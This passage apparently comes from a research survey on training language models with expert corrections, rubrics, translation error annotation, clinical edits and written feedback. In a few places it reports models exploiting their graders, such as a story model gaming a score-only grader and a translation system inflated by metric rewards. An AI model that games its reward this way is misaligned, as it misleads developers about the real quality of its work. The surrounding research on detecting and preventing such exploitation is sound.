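where $\delta_{k,i}$ is the verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict on it. The noise is largest when an answer's advantage depends on one heavy criterion. This should slow the learning of single tricks, but it should also slow the learning of whatever a critical criterion teaches. In the fever group, criterion A causes about two thirds of the noise in Answer 1's advantage. Yang, Guo and colleagues mention protecting critical criteria from being dropped, but they didn't try it.

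They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check progress on other questions. These are the results for the model with 8 billion parameters:

| Stronger grader's score | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 50% dropout | Science, no dropout | Science, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best during training | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Average over steps 400 to 600 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

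Dropout barely changed the best score, but it slowed the decline that followed. Even with dropout, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak. GPT-4o-mini also still gave credit that the stronger grader rejected on 37.2% of medical criteria, down from 40.4%.

Redundant criteria weaken the method. If three criteria ask for the same thing, dropping each with a probability of 50% removes all three only one time in eight. Grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping them together raised the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, most settings had only one run. Two medical runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with ordinary 50% dropout scored 26.2 and 23.1, while the run without dropout scored 23.2. That 3.1-point spread between repeated runs is smaller than the 7-point gain in science but larger than the 2-point gain in medicine.

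### Stopping early

Stopping the runs without dropout at their best point would have given scores of 31.2 in medicine and 67.5 in science, better than the late averages with dropout. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the training reward keeps rising. A stronger grader can check a sample of answers every 20 or 25 steps, which costs far less than using it for every reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no outside grader. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and measured how probable the same model found those answers without the rubric:

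$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big] \text{ per token}$$

$\Delta$ is normally negative, and it approaches 0 as the model's answers without the rubric become more like its answers with it. In all four runs, $\Delta$ closely tracked the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The test works because the model can already follow a rubric it can see. When given the medical criteria, the untrained model received a reward of 0.75 from the panel, about twice the highest reward it reached without them at any point in training with the weak grader.

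The signal can't be used to detect a bad rubric, since its target is an answer that follows the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, $\Delta$ kept improving to the end, yet judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained model's. To stop that run in time, a developer would need a judgement from outside the rubric, such as physicians comparing whole answers from successive stages of training.

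## How experts correct and annotate a model's output

An annotated correction of Answer 1 includes the sentence that the paediatrician would have added, which a reward of 0.62 leaves out. Professional translation has the most developed system for marking errors in this way. Medicine may soon have the most data, because doctors now routinely edit notes that language models draft.

### The parts of a correction

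A full annotated correction has five parts. Suppose Answer 1 opens with "First, take her temperature with a digital thermometer." The paediatrician could correct it like this:

| Part | What the paediatrician records |
|---|---|
| Marked passage | The gap before the first sentence |
| Type of error | Omission |
| Severity | Major |
| Replacement text | "A doctor must see your baby today. Call 111 or your GP surgery now." |
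| Reason | A fever at this age needs same-day assessment even if the baby seems well |

A developer can use the marked passage to find the fault, and the type and severity to count how often a model makes serious omissions. A model can learn to imitate the replacement text. The reason applies to more cases than the replacement does. For example, it would also rule out a reply that told the parents of a cheerful seven-week-old to wait until morning.

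Omissions are awkward to mark because there are no words to highlight. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) gave their annotators a special tag for omissions in translations, and a form for correcting medical replies needs something similar. A translator can find what is missing by comparing the translation with the source text, but a paediatrician has no source text and must know what the reply should have contained.

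### Marking errors in translation

European research projects developed Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) between 2012 and 2018 as a general system for recording translation errors. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted it for machine translation. A translator highlights each error and gives it a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a severity. Major errors may mislead the reader, while minor ones are noticeable but don't change the meaning. A neutral mark records the translator's own preference and carries no penalty.

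| Mark | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral | 0 |
| Segment too garbled to mark | 25 |

A segment is one or more sentences, and its score is the sum of its penalties. Translators mark at most five errors per segment, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25.

Suppose a clinic wants this advice in German: "A doctor must examine your baby today, even if she seems well. Keep breastfeeding as normal." A system produces "Ein Arzt kann Ihr Baby heute untersuchen. Stillen Sie wie normal weiter", and a translator marks five things:

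| Marked passage | Category | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "kann" means "can", not "must" | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "even if she seems well" is missing | Omission | Major | 5 |
| "wie normal" is clumsy | Awkward style | Minor | 1 |
| No full stop at the end | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| The translator would prefer "Kind" to "Baby" | Style | Neutral | 0 |

The segment scores 11.1. If a second translator marked the same errors but called the omission minor, the second score would be 7.1 and the average 9.1.

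MQM only subtracts points, so good sentences can't compensate for a bad one. For the fever replies, it would deduct five points from Answer 1 for leaving out the doctor. Answer 2 would lose two points if the paediatrician labelled its missing thermometer and feeding advice as minor errors. MQM would then correctly rank Answer 2 above Answer 1, whereas the weighted sum got the order wrong. But the result depends on the severity labels, and five clumsy phrases would lose as many points as leaving out the doctor.

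The general MQM guidelines recommend a fourth severity level, critical, worth 100 points against 10 for a major error. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because what counts as critical depends on how the translation is used. They chose 5 points for a major error because that weight ranked systems stably while still distinguishing between them, so the weight doesn't measure how much harm an error does. A medical version of their scheme would need to restore the critical level.

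### Experts and crowds

Freitag and colleagues tested their scheme on translations from the 2020 contest at WMT, the main machine translation conference. Professional translators annotated ten sets of translations from English to German and ten from Chinese to English, including some by humans. Three translators marked each segment. For comparison, crowd workers and a separate group of professionals rated the same translations on a plain scale from 0 to 6. These are the ranks of five of the German translations:

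| Translation | WMT's own ratings | Crowd, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human, heavily paraphrased | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku (machine) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OPPO (machine) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Researchers and translators supplied WMT's own German ratings. For Chinese to English, WMT used crowd workers, who ranked a human translation last of nine. Under MQM, the same translation ranked second of ten, behind only the other human translation.

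The table suggests that the choice of raters mattered more than the marking of errors, although people often cite this study as evidence for the latter. Professionals who gave a single number from 0 to 6 ranked the systems almost exactly as the MQM annotators did. Crowd workers using the same scale did not, but they also gave only one rating per segment, while the professionals gave three. Unlike a single score, MQM also identifies the types of error. The German machine translations lost more than four times as many points to mistranslation as the human ones, while the human translators more often added things that weren't in the source.

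### Current practice at WMT

MQM is expensive because it needs trained annotators, so Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues proposed a simpler method, Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators still highlight each error and mark it as minor or major, but they don't categorize it. They then score the whole segment from 0 to 100 with their highlights visible. In a test on 13 sets of English-to-German translations, ESA and a new round of MQM each ranked the two systems in the same order as WMT's earlier MQM annotation for 94.9% of system pairs.

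The individual marks were much less consistent. WMT's annotators had marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the new MQM annotators marked 0.53 on the same translations. When they repeated the task two months later, only 29% of errors overlapped with ones they had marked before, and 12% also had the same severity and category. The researchers had replaced parts of some translations with random words as an attention check. MQM annotators marked the random words 76% of the time and ESA annotators 56%, though an ESA annotator could also lower the score without marking anything.

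As with machine graders, averaging makes the rankings reliable but doesn't give a developer a complete list of the faults in one reply. An annotator may have left a sentence unmarked because they skimmed it.

WMT used ESA for most languages in 2025 and kept MQM for English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that two annotations per segment were standard under ESA. Annotators took between 23 and 101 seconds per segment of about 100 words, depending on the language pair. The correlation between annotators' scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.96, and slower annotation didn't improve agreement.

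Human translations are no longer reliably rated best. They reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it in 14 of 16. The organisers caution that annotators' stylistic preferences may partly explain the human translators' results.

The annotators also caught a failure that automatic scoring had missed. The translation system Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic metrics in nearly every language pair, including English to Egyptian Arabic, but annotators gave it 3.2 points out of 100 for that pair. Systems translating into Egyptian Arabic tended to write standard Arabic instead of the dialect. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had used two automatic metrics as the training reward, which Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for its inflated rank.

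For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) planned human evaluation of nearly every system and a contrastive form of ESA, in which annotators judge translations against one another. Annotators would treat a failure to follow instructions, such as a request for formal language, as a translation error. WMT also encouraged translators to prepare reference translations by correcting machine output. Full MQM remains in use elsewhere. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), two professionals independently assigned a category and a severity to each error in a set of web translations.

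### What an edit alone leaves unclear

MQM annotators record where an error is and how bad it is, but they write neither a replacement nor a reason. Ordinary editing produces the opposite: a replacement without any labels. Suppose the paediatrician simply rewrites Answer 1 and sends it back. Comparing the two versions reveals four changes, but not the explanations in the second column:

| Change | Why the paediatrician made it |
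|---|---|
| Adds "A doctor must see your baby today" | The reply is unsafe without it |
| Replaces a rectal reading with an armpit reading | British guidance prefers it, American guidance doesn't |
| Replaces "your little one" with "your baby" | The clinic's house style, or taste |
| Adds "because she has refused two feeds" | The parent mentioned it on the phone |

A model trained to imitate the edited reply cannot tell which edits correct mistakes and which only change the style. This training adds up the error on every token, so a long stylistic rewrite can count for more than a one-word correction such as "today".

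Two paediatricians might fix the same omission in this reply for the same reason, yet produce quite different edits. One might insert a sentence at the top and leave the rest alone. The other might also delete the thermometer instructions, because the NHS tells parents to call even if they only think the baby is hot.

*FineRadScore* (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could reproduce radiologists' line-by-line corrections to AI-written reports. Where a radiologist deleted a line and inserted a new one, GPT-4 often rewrote the line in one step. The final text could be the same even though the recorded edits differed, so counting matching edits understates agreement.

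Experts also don't endorse every edit that a colleague makes. *RADAR* (2026) is a test built from the differences between preliminary and final reports on CT scans. A radiologist with ten years' experience after certification fully agreed with 220 of the 255 real edits, partly agreed with 27 and disagreed with 8. The researchers had already removed edits about changes since an earlier scan, because nobody could check those from a single CT study. Similarly, nobody could check the fourth change to Answer 1 from the parent's question, which doesn't mention the refused feeds.

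### Training on clinical edits

*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied 30,000 patient encounters in which software drafted a note from the conversation and a clinician edited it. The paper estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one addition or change that the software's input doesn't support. These edits may well be correct, because the doctor examined the patient or knew of a test result. But a model trained on them learns to state findings it has no evidence for.

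Jeong and colleagues classify each edit by whether it changes clinical content or only presentation, and by whether the model's input supports it. They also distinguish edits that clinicians in general would want from those that reflect one person's habits, such as a preference for bullet points.

The real edits are private, so the training experiment used simulated ones. Three small models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital stays from a public set of patient records. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary that a clinician had actually written. Nurse practitioners checked 25 of the edits and found all of them reasonable. Training on the raw edits had these effects:

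| Model | Match with clinicians' terms, before and after | Accuracy out of 5, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.23, 0.36 | 2.32, 2.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.25, 0.38 | 3.39, 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29, 0.36 | 2.92, 1.95 |

After training, the summaries were more like a clinician's but less faithful to the patient's records. A team that measured only the similarity to a clinician's summaries would have considered the training a success.

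Next, GPT-5.5 labelled every edit, and the researchers reversed those that the records didn't support before training again. The models kept much of the improvement in clinical content, with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten of the hospital stays and in eight cases judged the untrained model's summary better supported by the records than the summary from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits was as good as the untrained one in six cases and better in three.

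Ten cases is a small sample, and the public records may lack notes that the original clinicians had, which would make some sound edits look unsupported. The result is still a strong reason not to train on raw edits, because the decline appeared in all three models.

Filtering out edits that reflected personal taste worked less well. GPT-5.5 labelled edits as general or personal, but its labels matched the experts' majority view on only 13 of 25 edits. The three experts who judged each edit were unanimous on just 16. Removing the edits labelled personal also reduced the gains in clinical content for two of the models, so some of those edits were probably useful.

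Corrections can improve the individual document even if nobody uses them to train a model. In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models in radiology* (2023), clinicians corrected AI-written chest X-ray reports, and other radiologists compared the results with the original human reports. In one set of cases, at least one radiologist rated the corrected report as good as or better than the original 66% of the time, compared with 54% for uncorrected reports. This is a lenient test because it required only one favourable rating.

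### HelpSteer3

HelpSteer3 covers general questions, science, coding and tasks in 13 languages besides English. More than 7,000 people contributed. The published data include written feedback on 81,642 responses and edited versions of 14,461, along with the feedback each editor followed.

That record made it easier to see that many early editors had ignored the feedback and changed whatever they themselves thought needed changing. These edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the feedback lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that deleting text was easier than writing it.

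Wang and colleagues trained one model to write feedback on a response and another to edit the response using that feedback. At first, the editing model returned about 30% of responses unchanged. Human editors leave most of a response alone, so a model can imitate them fairly well by copying. The team then trained a reward model to prefer good edits to unchanged copies and to edits that ignored the feedback. Reinforcement learning with this reward model stopped the copying.

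They tested the pair on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts for which a machine grader compares answers. One round of feedback and editing raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 62.4 to 74.8 and a stronger model's from 85.0 to 87.0. With many drafts and pieces of feedback per prompt, the stronger model reached 92.7. An editing model trained without the feedback scored slightly lower on these prompts but higher on easy ones.

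The preference for the edited answers was less clear. Annotators rated the full system better on 16 of 44 prompts, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time. The annotators were general staff, so the result provides little evidence about corrections by doctors or lawyers.

### What the reason costs

The closest measurement of how long labeling takes comes from translation. In the test by Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, the typical annotator spent 49 seconds on a segment with MQM and 34 seconds with ESA. Naming each error's category therefore added perhaps 15 seconds per segment, although different people used the two methods and the ESA annotators also had to give a score.

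Writing a reason takes longer than choosing a category. At 40 words a minute, the 50 to 250 words of feedback that HelpSteer3 required would take about one to six minutes just to type. The paediatrician's reason in the fever correction is only 14 words, or about 20 seconds of typing, because she already knows why she made the change.

Working out later why an expert made an edit is much slower. The nurse practitioners who sorted edits for Jeong and colleagues spent 22.5 hours on 75 judgements, or 18 minutes per judgement, and still often disagreed about which edits were personal. A team can avoid most of that work by asking the expert for the reason at the time of the edit. It could require a written sentence for major errors and offer buttons for other edits, labelled local guidance, taste, or information the model didn't have. For the rewritten Answer 1, the paediatrician would type one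 sentence and click three times.

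## Why the reason for a correction tells a model more than a score

The paediatrician needs about 20 seconds to type why she added the sentence about the doctor. That is worth her time if the reason gives a model useful information that her score and the new sentence don't.

### Eight explanations for one low score

Suppose the model is given only a score of 3 out of 10 for Answer 1. The table lists eight possible explanations for the score and shows which still fit after the model is given the paediatrician's rewrite, and then her reason. The rewrite adds one sentence at the top and leaves the rest alone. Her reason is that a fever at this age needs same-day assessment even if the baby seems well.

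| Possible explanation for the low score | Score only | With the rewrite | With the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply is too long | fits | ruled out | ruled out |
| The tone is too casual | fits | ruled out | ruled out |
| The thermometer advice is wrong | fits | ruled out | ruled out |
| The feeding advice is wrong | fits | ruled out | ruled out |
| Any sick child should see a doctor today | fits | fits | ruled out |
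| Any child with a fever should see a doctor today | fits | fits | ruled out |
| A feverish child should see a doctor today unless she seems well | fits | fits | ruled out |
| A feverish baby this young should see a doctor today, however well she seems | fits | fits | fits |
| Explanations left | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The rewrite rules out four explanations because the paediatrician made the reply longer and didn't change its tone or its advice on thermometers and feeding. This inference works only if she changes what is wrong and nothing else.

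A rubric verdict, like the rewrite, doesn't show which other children need a doctor. "Criterion A not met" identifies the missing advice to see a doctor, but the expert wrote criterion A for one six-week-old.

The four explanations that fit the rewrite recommend the same thing for this baby but not for other children:

| Explanation | Ten-week-old with a fever who seems well | Two-year-old with a fever who seems well |
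|---|---|---|
| Any sick child | Doctor today | Doctor today |
| Any child with a fever | Doctor today | Doctor today |
| Any feverish child unless she seems well | No visit for the fever alone | No visit for the fever alone |
| Any feverish baby this young | Doctor today | No visit for the fever alone |

Only the reason points to the last row, because an expert who believed that every feverish child needs a doctor would have had no cause to mention the baby's age. The model has to infer this, since the reason doesn't contradict that broader rule. "At this age" is also vague and could mean under six weeks or under six months. If the expert had written "under three months", the threshold that NICE and the NHS use, the model wouldn't have to guess about the ten-week-old.

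Scores could also identify the right explanation if there were enough of them on the right cases. A pass-or-fail score can at best halve the list, so it takes at least three to get from eight explanations to one. But someone has to think of asking about the two-year-old to separate the last four, because even a thousand scores on replies about six-week-olds whose parents don't mention how the baby seems would not separate them.

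### A formal result

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, turn this kind of elimination into mathematics. In each round, a learner chooses an action, such as an answer to a question, and receives a comment in words. The action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees. The learner's regret after $T$ rounds is the reward it has missed:

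$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(r_{\max} - \mathbb{E}[r(A_t)]\big)$$

Here $A_t$ is the action in round $t$ and $r_{\max}$ is the best possible reward. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each a description of the task that specifies the reward for every action. After each comment, it can drop the hypotheses that the comment contradicts.

Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of such a problem by its transfer eluder dimension. A learner makes a series of attempts and receives a comment on each. A new attempt is informative if two hypotheses fit all the earlier comments but predict clearly different rewards for it. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest series in which every attempt was informative when it was made. If it is small, a few comments are enough to predict the reward of any attempt. The older eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin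 Van Roy introduced in 2013, is the same idea for a learner who sees rewards instead of comments.

The main example is an answer with $L$ steps and $|S|$ options for each step, which earns a reward of 1 only if every step is right. The bounds give the order of growth, so the actual numbers may differ by a constant factor. The last column assumes six steps with ten options each.

| Feedback on each attempt | Bound on the dimension | 10 options, 6 steps |
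|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole answer is right | $\lvert S\rvert^L$ | 1,000,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | $\lvert S\rvert L$ | 60 |
| The correction of the first mistake | $L$ | 6 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

If a task has six steps with ten options each, a learner that hears only that its answer is wrong can rule out one combination out of a million. If it hears where the first mistake is, the earlier steps must be right, so it can solve one step at a time with at most ten tries for each. If it also hears the correction, each step takes one comment.

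Xu and colleagues also prove, more generally, that the transfer eluder dimension is no larger than the eluder dimension for rewards, up to a scaling of the measure, if hypotheses that predict different rewards also fit the comments differently. Writing "Good effort!" on every answer wouldn't meet this condition. When comments do meet it, learning from them is no harder than learning from scores.

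These results depend on three assumptions:

- The true hypothesis is in the learner's set, and the learner can work out the reward that each hypothesis implies.
- The learner can interpret feedback, meaning that it can tell how well a hypothesis fits a comment.
- The feedback is unbiased. Individual comments may be wrong, but on average no other hypothesis fits them better than the true one.

The last assumption is the most doubtful for human experts. It still holds if a paediatrician sometimes names the wrong fault by accident, as long as the errors cancel out, but it fails if the paediatrician dislikes long replies and regularly blames missing content instead.

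The full solution is the best feedback in the table, while the paediatrician's rewrite in the fever example left four possible explanations for the correction. The two differ because the table covers solving one fixed problem, where a learner who has the solution has nothing left to learn. A medical model also has to answer the next parent, and for that it needs the rule behind the solution. The result supports marking the passage and supplying the replacement, and makes it plausible that a reason would also help. The table doesn't measure that benefit, because none of its four rows is a reason in the paediatrician's sense.

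The researchers also give an algorithm, HELiX, that keeps every hypothesis consistent with the comments so far. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it tries the action with the highest reward that any of them predicts. Its regret grows at most in proportion to $T^{3/4}$ times the square root of the dimension, apart from smaller factors. Cutting the dimension from 1,000,000 to 60, a factor of about 17,000, therefore lowers this bound by a factor of about 130. The dimension can also overstate a problem's difficulty. If a comment names the best action but reveals nothing about the other rewards, the dimension can be infinite even though the learner can solve the problem in one step. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HELiX beat ordinary step-by-step prompting at Battleship and Minesweeper, but that experiment didn't compare comments with scores.

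### Comments on questions a model keeps failing

The experiment closest to the table of bounds is in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions, using only right-or-wrong rewards. After training, the model still failed all four tries on about 29% of those questions. The researchers then gave it one of three comments on each failed answer and asked it to try again.

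| Comment on the failed answer | Failed questions it then solved |
|---|---|
| The solution is incorrect | 7.05% |
| The solution is incorrect, and this is the right final answer | 6.88% |
| A step-by-step critique | 55.37% |

Giving the model the right final answer helped no more than telling it "incorrect". Supplying only the answer is like a lawyer correcting a memo's conclusion without marking the argument that led to the error. The critiques helped even though only 60% of them were valid. But another model wrote them, and a step-by-step critique can contain much of the worked solution, so some of the gain may come from the critic's mathematics rather than its explanation of the error.

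Zhang, Zhang and colleagues then added the corrected answers to the training data. With this method, Qwen3-8B averaged about 4.5 points higher on eight reasoning tests than with GRPO, which trains on rewards alone.

### Learning to do without the comment

When a parent asks about a feverish baby, the model has no paediatrician's critique to work from. It therefore has to learn from such critiques in training so that its first answer is good.

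Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, developed an early method for training language models on written feedback. A model summarised a Reddit post, and a paid annotator described the summary's most important shortcoming. The model used that comment to write five new versions and judged which followed it best. Training on the chosen versions taught the model to write such summaries from the post alone.

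The team collected comments on 5,000 summaries, and the same annotators also chose between pairs of summaries and wrote an ideal summary of each post. Training on the corrected summaries worked about as well as training on the human-written ones, or better. The best system used a model trained on the comments to write 64 summaries, then a reward model trained on the choices to pick one. Evaluators preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 50.8% of the time, which is a tie. The choices therefore contained information that the comments didn't, or at least the system made better use of the choices.

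Evaluators preferred the chosen version to a random one of the five 56% of the time. Picking the longest version did better, winning 65% of the time, so length may explain part of the improvement. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), an earlier paper by the same team, reported roughly human-level summaries from only 100 comments, but the researchers had written those comments themselves. The selection method from that paper did no better than chance on the more varied comments from paid annotators.

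Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, added written critiques to reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B answered a question, a much larger model criticised the answer, and Llama tried again. The team then used the critique to train Llama in one of two ways. In self-distillation, Llama learned to give its second answer when shown only the original question. In feedback modelling, it learned to predict the critique.

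Self-distillation needs some care with the reward. As in GRPO, the training software compares each answer's reward with an average. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and the critique makes each second try correct 95% of the time. All eight second tries will be correct about 66% of the time. If the software used their average, every advantage would then be 0 and the model would learn nothing from its corrected answers. Song and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward of the first attempts:

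$$A_i = R(\text{second answer}_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(\text{first answer}_j)$$

If three of the eight first answers were correct, each correct second answer gets an advantage of $1 - 0.375 = 0.625$. This advantage approaches zero only when the model can answer correctly without the critique.

These are the results for first answers, without any critique at test time:

| Test | Rewards only (GRPO) | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
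|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (route puzzles) | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, after training on the DAPO set | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing, out of 10) | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains were largest where the test closely resembled the training questions. Showing the model critiques wasn't enough by itself. When it saw critiques in training but received only ordinary rewards for its two answers, it solved 35.2% of the logic puzzles on the first try, slightly less than with no critiques.

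The critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the model it criticised, so the comparison with GRPO partly measures help from a stronger model. A better control replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation did worse with this sentence than with full critiques on both the logic puzzles and MATH500. The content of the critiques therefore mattered, but the control can't show how much of the benefit came from explaining mistakes and how much from hinting at solutions.

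### Which words to change

GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback to assign credit word by word. The model writes an answer and receives feedback $f$. It then rereads the answer with the feedback in its prompt and calculates how probable each token would have been if it had known. The advantage of a token $y_t$ is

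$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $x$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. Suppose Answer 1 opens with "First", as in "First, take her temperature", and the model gave that word a probability of 0.4. With the paediatrician's reason in the prompt, the probability drops to 0.1, so the advantage is $\log(0.1/0.4) = -1.39$. The method also looks at words the model could have written instead. If "A", as in "A doctor must see your baby today", rises from 0.02 to 0.30, its advantage is +2.71. Words in the feeding advice that are equally probable either way get 0. These probabilities are invented, but they show how one comment on a whole answer can become a separate instruction for each word.

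Hübotter and colleagues tested the method on 131 programming problems, with error messages and failed tests as feedback. Qwen3-8B solved 48.8% of them, compared with 41.2% after GRPO, and it reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. To find out why, they averaged the advantages over each answer, so that every word in it again got the same number. This version still beat GRPO but did worse than the word-by-word version, so both the information in the feedback and its precise placement helped.

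They also varied what the model saw when it reread its answer:

| Feedback | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 39.9% |
| A correct solution the model had found on another attempt | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |

This result is some of the best evidence for recording both a replacement and a reason. The model learned more from a working program, which showed what to write, together with an error message, which showed what went wrong, than from either alone. However, a person's explanation may be wrong, unlike an error message.

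The advantage shrank in smaller models, and with Qwen2.5-1.5B the method did worse than GRPO. A model can't use feedback to assign credit if it can't interpret it. Scheurer and colleagues found a similar effect of size when they asked GPT-3 models to remove particular words from a sentence. The model with 175 billion parameters succeeded 38.5% of the time, and the one with 6.7 billion succeeded 8.2% of the time. Models with 8 billion parameters now learn from much more complicated comments, so size is less of an obstacle than it was in 2023.

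### Graders trained on comments or on scores

In the experiments described so far, the model learned from comments on its own answers. A developer can instead use an expert's comments to train a grader that supplies the rewards. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) compared graders trained on comments with a grader trained on scores alone.

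Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert. Claude discussed each story's merits at length, then scored it out of 100. Training directly on Claude's scores raised them by 39 points but took on the order of 100,000 gradings, far more than a human expert could provide. Ye and Benton therefore trained a second copy of Qwen3-8B to grade stories as Claude did and used the grader's scores as the reward. Every few hundred steps, they collected new gradings from Claude and updated the grader. They measured each method by how much of the 39-point gain it recovered.

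| What the grader had to go on | Claude's gradings | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's grading instructions only | None for training | 8% |
| Rubrics based on Claude's comments | About 3,000 in total | Up to 35% |
| Comments and scores | 3,000, then 1,500 per update | About 80% |
| Comments only | 3,000, then 1,500 per update | About 80% |
| Comments and scores | 20,000, then 10,000 per update | 100% |

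Another grader was trained on the scores alone, with as much data as in the last row. After every update, the storyteller began exploiting it in fewer than 200 steps, and the grader's reward kept rising while Claude's ratings of the stories fell. By contrast, the grader trained only on comments did as well as the one trained on both comments and scores. An expert who finds it hard to choose between 62 and 67 could apparently skip the score and write only the comments.

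However, the graders trained on comments wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, while the score-only grader gave its score directly, so reasoning first may explain part of the difference. A fairer test would let a grader reason in its own words and train it only to match Claude's scores, but Ye and Benton didn't run one. They made this comparison only for stories and ran each method once or twice. Claude's comments may also be more orderly than a tired consultant's.

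The rubrics did surprisingly badly, even though turning comments into general rules should be efficient. Revisions after the first round brought little improvement. In a second test, where Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI safety research, rubrics recovered about 35% of the possible gain, slightly less than the 39% from a grader with only the expert's instructions. Training the grader on full comments recovered all of the possible gain with a tenth of the expert gradings.

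The right verdict may not be enough from a grader, because one that has to pick the better of two answers will be right half the time by guessing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compares graders' critiques with those that people wrote for HelpSteer3. The graders often chose the same answer as the people but gave a flawed critique. In mathematics, where a lucky guess is much less likely, a right answer rarely came with invalid reasoning.

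*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) turns the human explanations in HelpSteer3 into checklists. A grader's reward for choosing the right answer was multiplied by a reward for giving reasons that matched the checklist, so it couldn't earn the full reward by choosing correctly for the wrong reasons. This did better than rewarding the choice alone in an otherwise identical training run. When only the reasons were rewarded, graders gave verdicts that contradicted their own explanations.

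Developers can also convert written comments into criteria. *RLBFF* (2025) extracts yes-or-no principles from the HelpSteer3 comments, each with its supporting passages, and trains reward models to judge whether an answer satisfies a given principle. For the fever correction, the principle might be "sends feverish babies under three months to a doctor the same day". Unlike criterion A, this principle applies to more than one question.

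### Preferences with a reason attached

Choosing the better of two answers takes an expert less time than writing a full correction, and giving a short reason for the choice adds little time. The clearest tests of whether the reason helps come from robotics.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem much like the fever example. A simulated robot arm should pick up the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube is always red, so a reward model can match every preference using only colour. The researchers then swapped the colours and tested reward models given no reasons and reward models given the reason "the cube is larger".

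The reward model represents each movement of the robot as a list of numbers, $\phi$, and a language model represents the reason as another list, $\psi$. Hwang and colleagues split the movement into the part that points in the direction of the reason and the rest:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

They trained the model to explain each preference with $\phi_{\parallel}$ and penalised it if $\phi_{\perp}$ also led to different rewards for the two movements. A simpler method added the reason as an extra training signal without the penalty. The figures show how often each reward model preferred the right movement after training on two tasks:

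| Use of the reason | Same colours | Colours swapped | Colours swapped, camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% | 17% |
| Extra training signal | 94% | 62% | 29% |
| Movement split by the reason | 99% | 82% | 71% |

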